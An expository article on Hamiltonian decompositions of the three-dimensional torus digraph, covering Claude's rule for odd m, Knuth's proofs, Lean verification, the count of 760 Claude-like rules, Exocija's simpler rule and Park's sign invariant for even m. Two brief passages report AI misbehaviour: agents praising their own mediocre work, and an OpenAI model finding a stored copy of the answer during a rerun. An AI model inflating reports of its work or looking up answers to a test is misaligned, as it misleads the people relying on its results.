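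Claude wrote the rule as a Python program and tested it for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Each time, the program produced three Hamiltonian cycles that together used every arc. Claude got this result about one hour after the session began.

Stappers then ran the program for every odd m from 3 to 101 and found a perfect decomposition each time. His tests covered 50 values of m and about 40 million arcs, compared with 7,665 arcs in Claude's five tests. The extra tests mattered because the clock-and-carry criterion fails when some number in the construction shares a factor with m. If the rule had depended on a fixed step of 13, Claude's tests would not have revealed the problem, but Stappers would have found it at m = 13. He concluded that the odd case was solved and sent the news to Knuth, who still wanted a proof.

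A problem with a clear test also suits an AI agent working largely on its own. Engineers at Anthropic have observed that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is mediocre, particularly on tasks such as design, which have no pass-or-fail check. Here the check was whether the program found three cycles of length m³, and Stappers could run that check himself.

### Restarts, reruns and the even values

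Claude found the construction, but it did not work unattended for the hour. It sometimes stopped on random errors, and Stappers had to restart it, losing some of the earlier search results. Stappers also had to remind Claude after every two or three test programs to document its progress, as it had been told to do.

One success also does not show how often the same prompt would succeed. On the discussion site Hacker News, a user called lhl described attempts to repeat the result. In the first, an OpenAI model got stuck, searched for Knuth's note and found a copy that lhl had left on the computer. lhl removed the copy and ran the problem again with three models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex found different solutions for odd m from 5 up. Claude Opus 4.6 tried more approaches but "did not find any proofs". The reruns suggest that Claude's success was not guaranteed and that other models of the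 time could solve the odd case, but the set-up differed from Stappers's, and one run of each model is not enough to rank them.

After Claude succeeded with odd m, Stappers asked it to continue with even m. It seemed to get stuck, and eventually it could no longer write and run its exploration programs correctly. Stappers found this "very weird" and stopped the search. One reader on Hacker News guessed that Claude had run out of context, the limited amount of text a language model can process at once. Another replied that Stappers was already guarding against this with the restarts and the plan file. Knuth does not identify the cause in his note. Stappers tried again on 2 March, and after about four hours Claude had made some progress on even m but still had no general construction.

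## Claude's rule for odd m and why it works

Knuth simplified Claude's Python program and rewrote it in the programming language C. This table gives the rule in Knuth's version, with the coordinate that each cycle bumps:

| Layer | Condition | Permutation | Cycle 0 | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m−1 | 012 | i | j | k |
| s = 0 | j ≠ m−1 | 210 | k | j | i |
| 0 < s < m−1 | i = m−1 | 201 | k | i | j |
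| 0 < s < m−1 | i ≠ m−1 | 102 | j | i | k |
| s = m−1 | i = 0 | 210 | k | j | i |
| s = m−1 | i ≠ 0 | 120 | j | k | i |

For example, when m = 5, the coordinates of the vertex (4, 1, 2) add up to 7, which is 2 modulo 5, so the vertex lies in one of the middle layers. Since i equals m−1, the permutation is 201. Cycle 0 therefore goes to (4, 1, 3), cycle 1 to (0, 1, 2) and cycle 2 to (4, 2, 2).

Under the rule, no two arcs of the same cycle lead to the same vertex. In every layer, one cycle bumps the same coordinate everywhere, while the other two swap their bumps on a line of m exceptional vertices. In layer 0, for instance, cycle 1 always bumps j, and cycles 0 and 2 swap their bumps of i and k where j = m−1. Neither swapped bump changes j, so their arcs from the exceptional line lead to vertices with j = m−1, and their arcs from the rest of the layer lead to vertices with other values of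 j. The same argument works in the remaining layers, where the value of i determines the exceptional line and the swapped bumps, those of j and k, do not change i.

This argument works for even m too, so for any m, each of the three "cycles" consists of one or more separate loops that together visit every vertex once. The proof has to show that for odd m, each consists of only one loop.

### The first cycle for m = 3

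Cycle 0 follows these instructions:

- In layer 0, bump i if j = m−1, and otherwise bump k.
- In layers 1 to m−2, bump k if i = m−1, and otherwise bump j.
- In layer m−1, bump k if i = 0, and otherwise bump j.

For m = 3 they produce the tour that the first section arranged by layers. The next table sorts the same 27 vertices by their first coordinate and starts, like Knuth, at (0, 2, 2). The letter after each vertex is the coordinate the cycle bumps there. The tour runs down each column and continues at the top of the next.

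| Layer | i = 0 | i = 1 | i = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 2, 2) j | (1, 2, 1) j | (2, 2, 0) k |
| 2 | (0, 0, 2) k | (1, 0, 1) j | (2, 2, 1) j |
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) k | (1, 1, 1) k | (2, 0, 1) k |
| 1 | (0, 0, 1) j | (1, 1, 2) j | (2, 0, 2) k |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) k | (1, 2, 2) j | (2, 0, 0) j |
| 0 | (0, 1, 2) k | (1, 0, 2) k | (2, 1, 0) k |
| 1 | (0, 1, 0) j | (1, 0, 0) j | (2, 1, 1) k |
| 2 | (0, 2, 0) k | (1, 1, 0) j | (2, 1, 2) j |
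| 0 | (0, 2, 1) i | (1, 2, 0) i | (2, 2, 2) i |

Bumping i at (2, 2, 2) leads back to (0, 2, 2), which closes the tour. Each column contains all nine pairs (j, k), and the tour bumps i only at the bottom of a column. Knuth's proof shows that the same happens for every odd m.

### Knuth's proof for the first cycle

Let block i be the m² vertices whose first coordinate is i. Cycle 0 bumps i only at vertices in layer 0 with j = m−1. Block i has exactly one such vertex, (i, m−1, 1−i), because the coordinates of a vertex in layer 0 sum to 0 modulo m. The cycle can therefore leave block i only from this vertex. The next vertex is (i+1, m−1, 1−i), so this is the only entrance to block i+1. Replacing i with i−1 shows that the only entrance to block i is (i, m−1, 2−i), which lies in layer 1.

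It remains to show that the path visits every vertex of the block on its way from the entrance to the exit. The path meets layer 0 once every m steps, and the block has m vertices in layer 0. If the path meets all m of them, with the exit last, it has visited m × m vertices of the block. These vertices are all different, because a path that returned to an earlier vertex would repeat the same loop forever and never reach the exit.

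The instructions inside a block depend on i, and Knuth treats three cases.

In block 0, the path enters at (0, m−1, 2). It bumps j in layers 1 to m−2, passing through (0, 0, 2), (0, 1, 2) and so on to (0, m−3, 2) in layer m−1. There it bumps k and arrives in layer 0 at (0, m−3, 3). From then on, each round from layer 0 back to layer 0 bumps k twice, once in layer 0 and once in layer m−1. The values of k in layer 0 are therefore 3, 5, 7 and so on, modulo m. Because m is odd, k takes all m values, and the last is 1, which the path reaches at the exit, (0, m−1, 1).

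In blocks 1 to m−2, the path bumps k in layer 0 and j in all the other layers. Each round raises j by m−1, which lowers it by 1 modulo m. The path enters with j = m−1, so the values of j in layer 0 are m−2, m−3, …, 1, 0 and finally m−1, where the path leaves. This case works for every m.

In block m−1, the path bumps j in layer m−1 and k in every other layer, so each round raises j by 1. The path enters the block at (m−1, m−1, 3), and j takes the values 0, 1, …, m−1 in turn in layer 0. It exits at (m−1, m−1, 2), whose successor (0, m−1, 2) is the entrance to block 0. The path therefore closes after m blocks of m² vertices each, so its length is m³.

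For m = 5 the path meets layer 0 in this order:

| Block | Values of j in layer 0 | Change each round |
|---|---|---|
| i = 0 | 2, 0, 3, 1, 4 | −2 |
| i = 1, 2 or 3 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 4 | −1 |
| i = 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | +1 |

Every row contains all five values and ends with 4, the value at which the path can leave the block.

### The return maps of the three cycles

Knuth proves the first cycle Hamiltonian in the body of the note and gives the other two in an appendix, where he lists the order in which each visits the vertices of layer 0. The same method, using return maps, works for all three cycles. Since i and j identify a vertex of layer 0, and bumping k changes neither, one only has to count the bumps of i and j in m steps to find each map.

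**Cycle 0.** In layer 0 the cycle raises i by 1 if j = m−1, and otherwise leaves it alone. Call the result i′. The coordinate i then stays at i′ for the rest of the round, and the bumps of j depend on its value. If i′ is 0, the cycle bumps j in the m−2 middle layers only, a change of −2. If i′ is m−1, it bumps j once, in the last layer. For any other i′ it bumps j in all m−1 layers after layer 0, a change of −1. The return map is therefore

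(i, j) → (i′, j + δ(i′)),

with δ(0) = −2, δ(m−1) = 1 and δ = −1 for all other values.

The clock-and-carry criterion does not apply to this map, because each coordinate affects the other, but we can still follow the map because i can change only when j is m−1. As it enters block i, the map adds δ(i) to j = m−1, and it keeps adding δ(i) until j is m−1 again. If δ(i) is relatively prime to m, this takes exactly m applications, and j takes every value. The map then moves to the next block, and after m blocks it has visited all m² pairs and returned to its start. The values −1 and 1 are always relatively prime to m, and −2 is when m is odd.

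**Cycle 1.** This cycle bumps j throughout layer 0 and i throughout the m−2 middle layers. By the time it reaches layer m−1, i has fallen by 2 modulo m. There it bumps j if i is now 0 and k otherwise. Since i is now 0 only if it began the round at 2, the return map is

(i, j) → (i − 2, j + 1), with one more added to j when i = 2.

The clock-and-carry criterion applies with i as the clock and j accumulating the carries. The clock step is −2, which is coprime to m because m is odd. Over one turn of the clock, j increases by 1 in each of the m applications of the return map and by 1 more when i is 2. The total is m+1, which is 1 modulo m and therefore also coprime to m, so the return map is a single cycle.

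For m = 5, (0, 0) is followed by (3, 1), (1, 2), (4, 3), (2, 4) and (0, 1). These five steps return i to 0 and raise j by 1, so five such rounds cover all 25 pairs. Knuth's appendix gives the same order for general m. The vertices of layer 0 appear in groups of m, and each group starts with i = 0 and with j one higher than at the start of the previous group.

**Cycle 2.** In layer 0 this cycle bumps i, unless j = m−1, in which case it bumps k. In the m−2 middle layers it bumps j if i = m−1, and k otherwise. In the last layer it always bumps i. In one round, i therefore rises by 2, or by 1 if j = m−1. If i returns to 0 at the end of the round, j falls by 2; otherwise j stays the same.

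If the map starts from a pair (0, j) with j different from m−1, i takes the values 0, 2, 4, …, m−1, 1, 3, …, m−2, which are all the values modulo an odd m. If j is m−1, i takes the values 0, 1, 2, …, m−1. In both cases, the first m pairs are all the pairs with that j, and the next pair is (0, j−2). Because m is odd, repeated steps of −2 reach every value of j, so the map visits all m² pairs before it returns to its start.

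For m = 5, the map takes (0, 0) to (2, 0), (4, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0) in turn, and then to (0, 3). The next groups have j = 3, 1, 4 and 2. In the group with j = 4, the values of i come in their natural order.

All three return maps are single cycles, so by the test in the first section, all three cycles of the digraph are Hamiltonian. The rule therefore decomposes the digraph into three Hamiltonian cycles for every odd m ≥ 3.

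### Where the proof uses the oddness of m

The proof uses the oddness of m only to show that steps of 2 reach every value modulo m. Cycle 0 needs this only in the block with i = 0, and cycle 1 needs it for the clock. Cycle 2 needs it twice, for the steps of i within a group and for the steps of j from one group to the next.

The only other steps or totals that must share no factor with m are 1 and −1, and they never share one. The rule therefore works for composite odd numbers such as 9, 15 or 105 as well as for primes such as 7. The proof also rules out a failure that first appears just beyond the range of Stappers's tests, for example at m = 103.

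For even m, steps of 2 reach only half the values. With m = 4, cycle 0 enters block 0 at j = 3, and the values of j in layer 0 are then 1 and 3. The path has reached the exit after visiting eight of the block's 16 vertices. It goes on through the other three blocks, visits all 48 of their vertices and closes after 56 steps. The eight vertices it has missed form a loop of their own:

(0, 0, 0) → (0, 0, 1) → (0, 1, 1) → (0, 2, 1) → (0, 2, 2) → (0, 2, 3) → (0, 3, 3) → (0, 0, 3) → (0, 0, 0).

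A test that starts at (0, 0, 0), as Knuth's program does, returns to its starting point after eight steps instead of 64. A test starting at (1, 0, 0) would return after 56.

The other two cycles break up further. For m = 4 the return maps give these loops:

| Cycle | Number of loops | Lengths in the digraph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 56, 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 32, 16, 16 |
| 2 | 5 | 24, 16, 8, 8, 8 |

The lengths in each row add up to 64 because the rule still has no collisions. It divides all 192 arcs into ten loops instead of three.

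Cycle 0 stays close to Hamiltonian as m grows. For every even m, it has exactly two loops, and the shorter has m²/2 vertices. For m = 100, that is 5,000 of the million vertices, or 0.5%.

Cycle 1 does worse when m is even, splitting into m/2 + 1 or m/2 + 2 loops. By a lemma in *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori*, if the carries over one turn of a clock loop add up to K, the full map has gcd(m, K) loops above that clock loop. For even m, the clock of cycle 1 has two loops, one through the odd values of i and one through the even values. The carries on the odd loop total m/2, which gives m/2 loops. The carries on the even loop, which include the extra carry at i = 2, total m/2 + 1, which gives one or two more. For m = 100, cycle 1 has 51 loops.

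Cycle 2 has m+1 loops when m is even. If i is odd and j is not m−1, the map keeps adding 2 to i, so i never reaches 0 and therefore j never changes. This accounts for m−1 of the loops, one for each possible value of j.

Changing a few entries for block 0 might fix cycle 0, but any such change also takes arcs from the other two cycles, which have their own breaks. Another, more general obstruction involves the signs of the permutations and is better discussed with the constructions for even m.

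### From a program to a checked proof

Claude found the rule, and both Claude and Stappers tested it. In Knuth's account, Claude reported test results but gave no general argument. Knuth proved that the rule works for every odd m. His revision dated 2 March 2026 already contained the proof, along with the appendix on the other two cycles.

Two days later, on 4 March, Kim Morrison of the Lean community posted a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Knuth heard about it from Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who promotes Lean, and welcomed it "because I've been getting more errorprone lately".

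Knuth's appendix contained a slip that did not affect the theorem. It gave the range for bumping i in cycle 1 as 0 < s < m+1. Since s is never more than m−1, this range includes layer m−1, for which the next two instructions specify bumps of j or k. A reader who followed the first instruction in that layer would bump j once and i m−1 times in every round. The return map would then be (i, j) → (i−1, j+1), and the cycle would close after m² steps, or nine for m = 3. Knuth corrected the range to 0 < s < m−1 in the revision of 16 March. The C program always had the right condition.

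Lean does not accept a proof that contains this kind of error. The user states the theorem in a formal language and builds the proof, usually with tactics, which are small programs that fill in routine steps. Each tactic must produce a complete formal argument, which a small central program called the kernel checks against the rules of logic. According to Lean's reference manual, a bug in a tactic does not endanger the result, because the kernel would reject any faulty argument the tactic produced.

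Such a check covers all odd values of m at once, because m is a variable in the formal theorem, whereas running the rule tests only the values tried. The kernel would reject any step that assumed without justification that repeatedly adding 2 reaches every value modulo m. The proof would have to include the reason, which is that 2 and an odd m have no common factor.

People still have to check that a Lean proof has no gaps, which an author can leave by writing the word "sorry". A theorem may look complete in the editor even though it relies on another theorem with a gap, but a command that lists the axioms behind the theorem exposes this. For an ordinary complete proof, the list should contain nothing beyond three standard axioms, one of which is a form of the axiom of choice. Users also have to trust Lean's kernel and the logic it implements. Lean's manual recommends stronger checks for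 proofs that might be deliberately misleading, a class in which it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The strictest check builds the proof in an isolated environment and compares the theorem it proves with a separate, trusted copy of the statement.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If the statement required three Hamiltonian cycles but omitted the condition that they share no arcs, Claude's near miss in exploration 27, three cycles that overlapped, would satisfy it. Lean would then certify a proof that left Knuth's problem unsolved. A reader relying on a Lean proof of this theorem therefore has to read its definitions and final statement, which are short, but can leave the checking of the proof steps to Lean's kernel.

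## The 760 rules of the same kind and a simpler one

Once he had a proof of Claude's rule, Knuth asked how many other rules of the same kind solve the problem for odd m. By 2 March 2026 he had the exact answer, 760, which he found by going back to the smallest case, m = 3.

Knuth calls a decomposition "Claude-like" if its direction rule depends only on whether each of i, j and s is 0, is m−1, or lies in between. Claude's rule qualifies because each of its conditions compares i, j or s with 0 or m−1. Three possibilities for each of three numbers make 27 combinations, so a Claude-like rule is a list of 27 permutations, however large m is. When m = 3, the only value in between is 1, so each combination corresponds to one of the 27 vertices. Every direction rule for m = 3 therefore also defines a Claude-like rule for every larger m, though that rule may not give Hamiltonian cycles.

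### Stretching a cycle

The same idea applies to a single cycle. Suppose C is a Hamiltonian cycle for m = 3, and (I, J, K) is a vertex of a larger digraph. Knuth's recipe for the next step from (I, J, K) is as follows:

1. Compute the sum S = I + J + K modulo m.
2. Shrink I, J and S to numbers i, j and s from 0 to 2. The value 0 stays 0, m−1 becomes 2, and every value in between becomes 1.
3. Let k = s − i − j modulo 3.
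4. Bump the coordinate that C bumps at (i, j, k).

Knuth calls C generalizable if this recipe gives a Hamiltonian cycle for every odd m ≥ 3.

His example is the vertex (3, 0, 1) with m = 5. The coordinates add up to 4, which is m−1, so s = 2. The recipe also gives i = 1 and j = 0, so k = 2 − 1 − 0 = 1. The next step therefore depends on what C does at (1, 0, 1). The first of Claude's three cycles bumps j there, so its stretched version goes from (3, 0, 1) to (3, 1, 1).

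The recipe computes k from i, j and s instead of shrinking K directly. At the vertex (1, 1, 1), for instance, the sum is 3, and i, j and s are all 1. So k is 1 − 1 − 1, which is 2 modulo 3, and the stretched cycle does what C does at (1, 1, 2), even though K is 1.

Most Hamiltonian cycles for m = 3 do not remain Hamiltonian when stretched this way. Knuth's counterexample is the first cycle in dictionary order, which starts (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 2), (0, 1, 2). Its stretched version for m = 5 returns to (0, 0, 0) after 75 steps instead of 125.

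The 75 vertices that Knuth prints include all 25 with i = 0 and all 25 with i = 4, but only 10, 5 and 10 of those with i = 1, 2 and 3. In the original cycle, the only way out of the block i = 1 is a bump of i at (1, 1, 0), where j = 1 and s = 2. For m = 5 this becomes a bump of i wherever s = 4 and j is 1, 2 or 3, so each middle block has three exits, and the route takes one of them before it has visited all of the block's vertices. Claude's first cycle avoids this because it leaves a block only where s = 0 and j = m−1. Neither condition involves a value strictly between 0 and m−1, so each block still has exactly one exit when m grows.

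### From 11,502 cycles to 760 decompositions

Knuth found that the digraph for m = 3 has 11,502 Hamiltonian cycles. Of these, 1,012 give a Hamiltonian cycle when extended to m = 5, and 996 of those also do so for m = 7. The other 16 fail at m = 7, so success at m = 5 does not guarantee success for larger odd m. Knuth states that the 996 generalize to all odd m, but he prints proofs only for the three in Claude's rule.

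He then needed to find which cycles could be combined into a decomposition. This is an exact cover problem, in which one chooses sets from a given collection so that every item belongs to exactly one chosen set. Here the items are the 81 arcs, and each Hamiltonian cycle is a set of 27 of them. A decomposition is a choice of three cycles that covers every arc once.

There are about 250 billion ways to choose three cycles out of 11,502, but a solver does not have to try them all. It can pick one arc and try only the 3,834 cycles that contain it, which by symmetry are a third of the total. After each choice it discards every cycle that shares an arc with the chosen one. Knuth has long worked on such methods. *DLX1* (2017) is the first in a series of exact cover solvers he wrote while preparing another part of *The Art of Computer Programming*.

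The exact cover problem for m = 3 has 4,554 solutions. In 760 of them, all three cycles are generalizable.

To get from these 760 solutions to rules for larger m, Knuth proved that a Claude-like rule solves the problem for every odd m ≥ 3 if and only if its three cycles for m = 3 are all generalizable.

The proof relies on a Claude-like rule using the same 27 permutations for every m. At a vertex (I, J, K), the rule uses the permutation for the shrunken values i, j and s. Each of the three cycles therefore bumps the same coordinate as it does at the corresponding vertex for m = 3, as the stretching recipe requires.

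To prove the theorem, first suppose the rule is valid for all odd m. Then its three cycles for m = 3 are Hamiltonian, and so are all their stretched versions, so the cycles are generalizable. Conversely, if the three cycles for m = 3 are generalizable, the rule gives three Hamiltonian cycles for every odd m. These cycles share no arcs, because the rule assigns a permutation at each vertex, so the three cycles leave it along different arcs.

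The number of Claude-like decompositions that work for all odd m is therefore exactly 760. This count depends on Knuth's statement about the 996 cycles. With only the tests at m = 5 and m = 7, 760 would be an upper limit.

Claude guessed that its solution for m = 3 would extend to larger m. About one in six of the 4,554 solutions for m = 3 extends by Knuth's recipe, so a solution picked at random would have had a fair chance of working. Knuth had solved m = 3 before he posed the exercise. The hard part was to see that a solution for 27 vertices might already contain the general rule. Claude did not pick its solution at random, however, because it had noticed that a single coordinate determined the choice in each layer.

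### The uneven roles of i, j and k

The digraph is symmetric in its three coordinates, but the recipe is symmetric only in i and j, because it shrinks i, j and s and then works out k. Rotating the coordinates of a solution for m = 3, so that ijk becomes jki, gives another solution for m = 3, but its stretched version may behave quite differently.

Knuth was surprised that 136 of the 760 solutions remain generalizable after this rotation. That is 18%, only slightly more than the 17% of all 4,554 solutions that are generalizable before it. No solution is generalizable under all three arrangements ijk, jki and kij.

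If any of the three coordinates can play the part of k, 1,872 of the 4,554 solutions for m = 3 extend to all odd m, or about 41%. Each of the three arrangements has 760 solutions, which add up to 2,280. Each pair of arrangements shares 136 solutions, and no solution belongs to all three, so that sum counts 408 solutions twice.

### Exocija's rule

Knuth wondered whether Claude's decomposition was the "nicest" of the 760. He looked at several others, found that they behaved somewhat differently, and reported on 2 March that none of them was nicer.

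Within days he received one that was. It came from a correspondent whom Knuth identifies in his revision of 16 March only by the pseudonym "Exocija". The rule is:

| Layer | Condition | Permutation | Cycle 0 | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m−1 | 201 | k | i | j |
| s = 0 | j ≠ m−1 | 021 | i | k | j |
| 0 < s < m−1 | none | 012 | i | j | k |
| s = m−1 | j = 0 | 102 | j | i | k |
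| s = m−1 | j ≠ 0 | 120 | j | k | i |

Unlike Claude's rule, this one does not depend on i. In the m−2 middle layers it does not depend on j either, and each cycle bumps its own coordinate. For m = 101, these layers contain 98% of the vertices.

The rule depends only on whether j and s are 0, m−1 or neither, so it is Claude-like, and the theorem implies that it must be among the 760. Knuth found that it was number 369 and remarked that he would have discovered it himself if he had looked carefully through the whole list.

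Exocija told Knuth on 6 March that the proof came from manually pasting text back and forth between two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Knuth describes how the proof came about, but doesn't say whether Exocija or one of the models first wrote down the rule.

Knuth called the rule "probably the simplest possible" to compute. The first section showed that a rule that depends on the layer alone cannot work, so every solution must use at least one coordinate besides s, and Exocija's uses only one.

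Second, a rule with 012 in all layers but one can never work either. Suppose only layer 0 differs from 012. If cycle 0 bumps i at some vertex of layer 0, it also bumps i in all the other layers, so it returns to that vertex after m steps. Cycle 0 must therefore never bump i in layer 0. By the same argument, cycle 1 must never bump j there, and cycle 2 must never bump k. Only the permutations 120 and 201 meet these conditions.

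The permutations 120 and 201 cannot both occur in the layer. Suppose a vertex v has the permutation 120, so that cycle 0 bumps j there. Raising j by 1 and lowering k by 1 gives another vertex u of the layer. Bumping k at u leads to the same vertex as bumping j at v, so if u had the permutation 201, cycle 0 would enter that vertex twice. Hence u also has 120. In the same way, cycle 1 forces 120 at the vertex reached from v by raising k and lowering i. Repeating these two moves reaches every vertex of layer 0, so the whole layer has the same permutation. The rule then depends on the layer alone, which is impossible. A rule of this form therefore needs at least two exceptional layers, and Exocija's rule has exactly two.

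### The proof for odd m

The simplest rule to compute has a shorter proof than Claude's rule, although Knuth thought it "might perhaps not have the simplest proof". The proof is shorter because the clock-and-carry criterion applies directly to all three cycles, whereas for Claude's rule it applies only to cycle 1.

First, the cycles must have no collisions. *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*, which contains Exocija's proof, assumes this without proof, but it is easy to check. In layers 0 and m−1, one cycle always bumps j, and the other two swap their bumps of i and k on a line of constant j. Neither of these bumps changes j, so the argument for Claude's rule also applies here. In the middle layers, each cycle has only one kind of bump.

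We can now find the return maps by counting how many times i and j are bumped in m steps from a vertex of layer 0 with coordinates i and j. A condition in square brackets equals 1 if true and 0 if false.

**Cycle 0** bumps i in layer 0 unless j = m−1. It bumps i in each of the m−2 middle layers and j in the last layer. If j is not m−1, i rises by m−1, which is the same as falling by 1 modulo m. If j is m−1, i falls by 2.

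**Cycle 1** was the example for the criterion in the first section. Each round lowers j by 2, and it raises i once if j started at m−1 and once if j started at 2.

**Cycle 2** bumps j first, then k throughout the middle layers. In the last layer it bumps i, unless j is now 0, which happens when j started at m−1.

In all three maps, j is the clock and i collects the carries:

| Cycle | Return map takes (i, j) to | Clock step | Total of the carries, modulo m |
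|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (i − 1 − [j = m−1], j + 1) | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | (i + [j = m−1] + [j = 2], j − 2) | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | (i + [j ≠ m−1], j + 1) | 1 | −1 |

Over one turn of the clock, the carries in cycle 0 add up to −m − 1, which is −1 modulo m. Cycle 2 has m − 1 carries of 1, which also add up to −1 modulo m. Cycle 1 has two carries of 1, which add up to 2. When m = 3, both fall on j = 2 because m − 1 = 2, but the total is still 2.

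The numbers 1 and −1 have no factor greater than 1 in common with any m, so cycles 0 and 2 are Hamiltonian for every m > 2. Cycle 1 is Hamiltonian exactly when 2 and m have no such common factor, which means when m is odd. This completes the proof.

Exocija's own proof handles cycles 0 and 2 with a change of coordinates that gives both the same return map. It replaces i with x = i + j for cycle 0 and with x = i − j for cycle 2. In both cases, the return map leaves x unchanged and raises j by 1, except that x falls by 1 whenever j wraps round from m−1 to 0. With m = 5, cycle 0 goes from (0, 0) through (4, 1), (3, 2), (2, 3) and (1, 4), where i + j is always 0 modulo 5. Cycle 2 goes from (0, 0) through (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), where i − j is always 0. Both then go to (4, 0) and start the next group of five.

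Park gives another rule for odd m that departs from 012 only in layers 0 and 1. It does so at every vertex of those layers, and within each layer the permutation depends only on whether k = 0. If we swap the names j and k and subtract 1 from every i, the exceptional layers become m−1 and 0 and the condition becomes j = 0. The renamed rule is also Claude-like, so Park's rule corresponds to another of Knuth's 760. Again two of the three cycles are Hamiltonian for every m, and the third has a clock step of −2.

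For even m, Exocija's rule comes much closer to a solution than Claude's. Only cycle 1 fails. Its clock splits into one loop through the even values of j and another through the odd values. The carry at j = 2 falls on the even loop and the carry at j = m−1 on the odd one, so each loop has a total of 1. The lemma on loops from *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* then implies that the return map has one loop over each. Cycle 1 therefore consists of two loops of length m³/2 for every even m. For m = 100, Exocija's rule divides the arcs into four loops, two through all million vertices and two through half a million each, whereas Claude's rule produces 154 loops and Park's 104.

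## Even m: why the odd method fails and the first solution

For even m, Exocija's rule gives four loops, one more than a decomposition has. Park found an invariant that shows why exchanging arcs between two of the cycles, even repeatedly with different pairs, can never remove the extra loop. This does not rule out a solution by another method. By 6 March 2026, Ho Boon Suan, a friend of Knuth's in Singapore, had used two OpenAI models to find a different kind of rule for every even m from 8 up, along with a proof.

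### Signs and loops

Any permutation can be carried out by swapping two objects at a time. The number of swaps can vary, but for a given permutation it is either always even or always odd. The sign of the permutation is +1 if the number is even and −1 if it is odd. When one permutation follows another, their signs multiply.

A loop through L objects takes L − 1 swaps. A permutation of N objects with n loops therefore takes N − n swaps, where an object that stays in place counts as a loop of length 1.

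In a direction rule without collisions, each of the three cycles is a permutation of the m³ vertices, because it sends every vertex to the next one. When m is even, m³ is even, so a cycle has sign +1 if it consists of an even number of loops and −1 if it consists of an odd number. Under the rule 012, each cycle has m² loops, so all three signs and their product are +1. In a decomposition, each cycle is a single loop, so all three signs and their product are −1.

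For even m, the product therefore determines whether the total number of loops is even or odd. A decomposition has three loops, an odd number. The totals found earlier for the rules of Claude, Exocija and Park are all even because of the invariant.

For odd m there is no conflict. A single loop takes m³ − 1 swaps, and m² loops take m³ − m² swaps. Both numbers are even, so the product is +1 in either case.

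### Kempe swaps

A Kempe swap exchanges the arcs of two cycles at a set of vertices chosen to avoid collisions. The name comes from Alfred Kempe, who swapped colours in a similar way in his flawed 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem.

Such a set for cycles 0 and 1 can start at any vertex v₀. Cycle 0's arc from v₀ leads to a vertex that cycle 1 enters from some vertex v₁. Cycle 0's arc from v₁ leads to a vertex that cycle 1 enters from v₂, and so on until the sequence returns to v₀. These vertices form a closed alternating set. The arcs of cycle 0 and cycle 1 from these vertices lead to the same destinations in a different order, so the two cycles can exchange their arcs at all of them and each will still enter every vertex exactly once.

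Under the rule 012, going forward along cycle 0 and back along cycle 1 raises i by 1 and lowers j by 1, so the closed set is a line of m vertices with the same k. Every closed set lies within one layer, because each step forward is followed by a step back. Each layer is a union of closed sets, so two cycles can also exchange their arcs throughout a layer.

Park's theorem is that a Kempe swap never changes the product of the three signs. To prove it, take a closed set of n vertices, numbered as above. After the swap, cycle 0 leaves v₁ by cycle 1's old arc, which leads to the vertex that cycle 0 used to reach from v₀. The new cycle 0 therefore acts as if it first moved one place back around the set and then followed its old arc. The new cycle 1 acts as if it first moved one place forward. Each move is a loop through n vertices, so both cycles change sign if n is even and neither does if n is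 odd. The third cycle is unaffected, so the product of the three signs stays the same.

For even m, no series of Kempe swaps can therefore lead from 012, with product +1, to a decomposition, with product −1.

This explains why the odd rules in the previous sections fail for every even m. In each layer, each rule uses one permutation everywhere except on a line, where two cycles exchange their bumps. Kempe swaps can produce any such pattern from 012 by reordering the cycles throughout the layer and then exchanging two of them on the line, so choosing other lines or permutations for the layers cannot make the method work for even m.

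It also follows that if two cycles of such a rule are Hamiltonian, the third has an even number of loops. The lowest possible total is four loops, as *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* notes in more general terms, and Exocija's rule achieves it. Getting from four loops to three requires rearranging the arcs of all three cycles in a way that no series of two-cycle exchanges can reproduce.

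Whether such a rearrangement exists depends on m, and for m = 2 there is none. The arcs from layer 0 to layer 1 run once along each of the cube's twelve edges, and so do the arcs back to layer 0. The cube's edges form a planar network (one that can be drawn on paper without crossings). Its corners split into two groups of four, each edge joins a corner in one group to a corner in the other, and three edges meet at each corner. *Counting edge-Kempe-equivalence classes for 3-edge-colored cubic graphs* (2012) proves that Kempe swaps can turn any valid colouring of the edges in three colours into any other, for a class of networks that includes this one. Every collision-free rule for m = 2 therefore has product +1, which gives a second proof that no decomposition exists.

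For m ≥ 3, the arcs between two layers form a hexagonal mesh on a torus. This mesh is not planar, so the theorem does not apply. Decompositions exist for even m ≥ 4, so swaps starting from 012 cannot reach every rule.

### Park's five swaps

For odd m, five Kempe swaps are enough to turn 012 into a decomposition. Park's recipe is:

1. Swap cycles 0 and 1 where s = 0 and k = 0.
2. Swap cycles 0 and 2 throughout layer 0.
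3. Swap cycles 0 and 1 throughout layer 0.
4. Swap cycles 0 and 1 where s = 1 and k = 0.
5. Swap cycles 0 and 2 throughout layer 1.

The swaps change the permutations as follows:

| Vertices | Swaps that apply | Permutation, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0, k = 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 012 → 102 → 201 → 021 |
| s = 0, k ≠ 0 | 2, 3 | 012 → 210 → 120 |
| s = 1, k = 0 | 4, 5 | 012 → 102 → 201 |
| s = 1, k ≠ 0 | 5 | 012 → 210 |
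| all other layers | none | 012 |

If we label the vertices of layer 0 by i and k, then k is the clock in all three return maps. As before, a condition in square brackets equals 1 if true and 0 if false.

| Cycle | Return map takes (i, k) to | Clock step | Total of the carries, modulo m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (i − 2 + [k = 0], k + 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (i + [k = m−1], k + 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (i + 2 − 2[k = 0], k − 2) | −2 | −2 |

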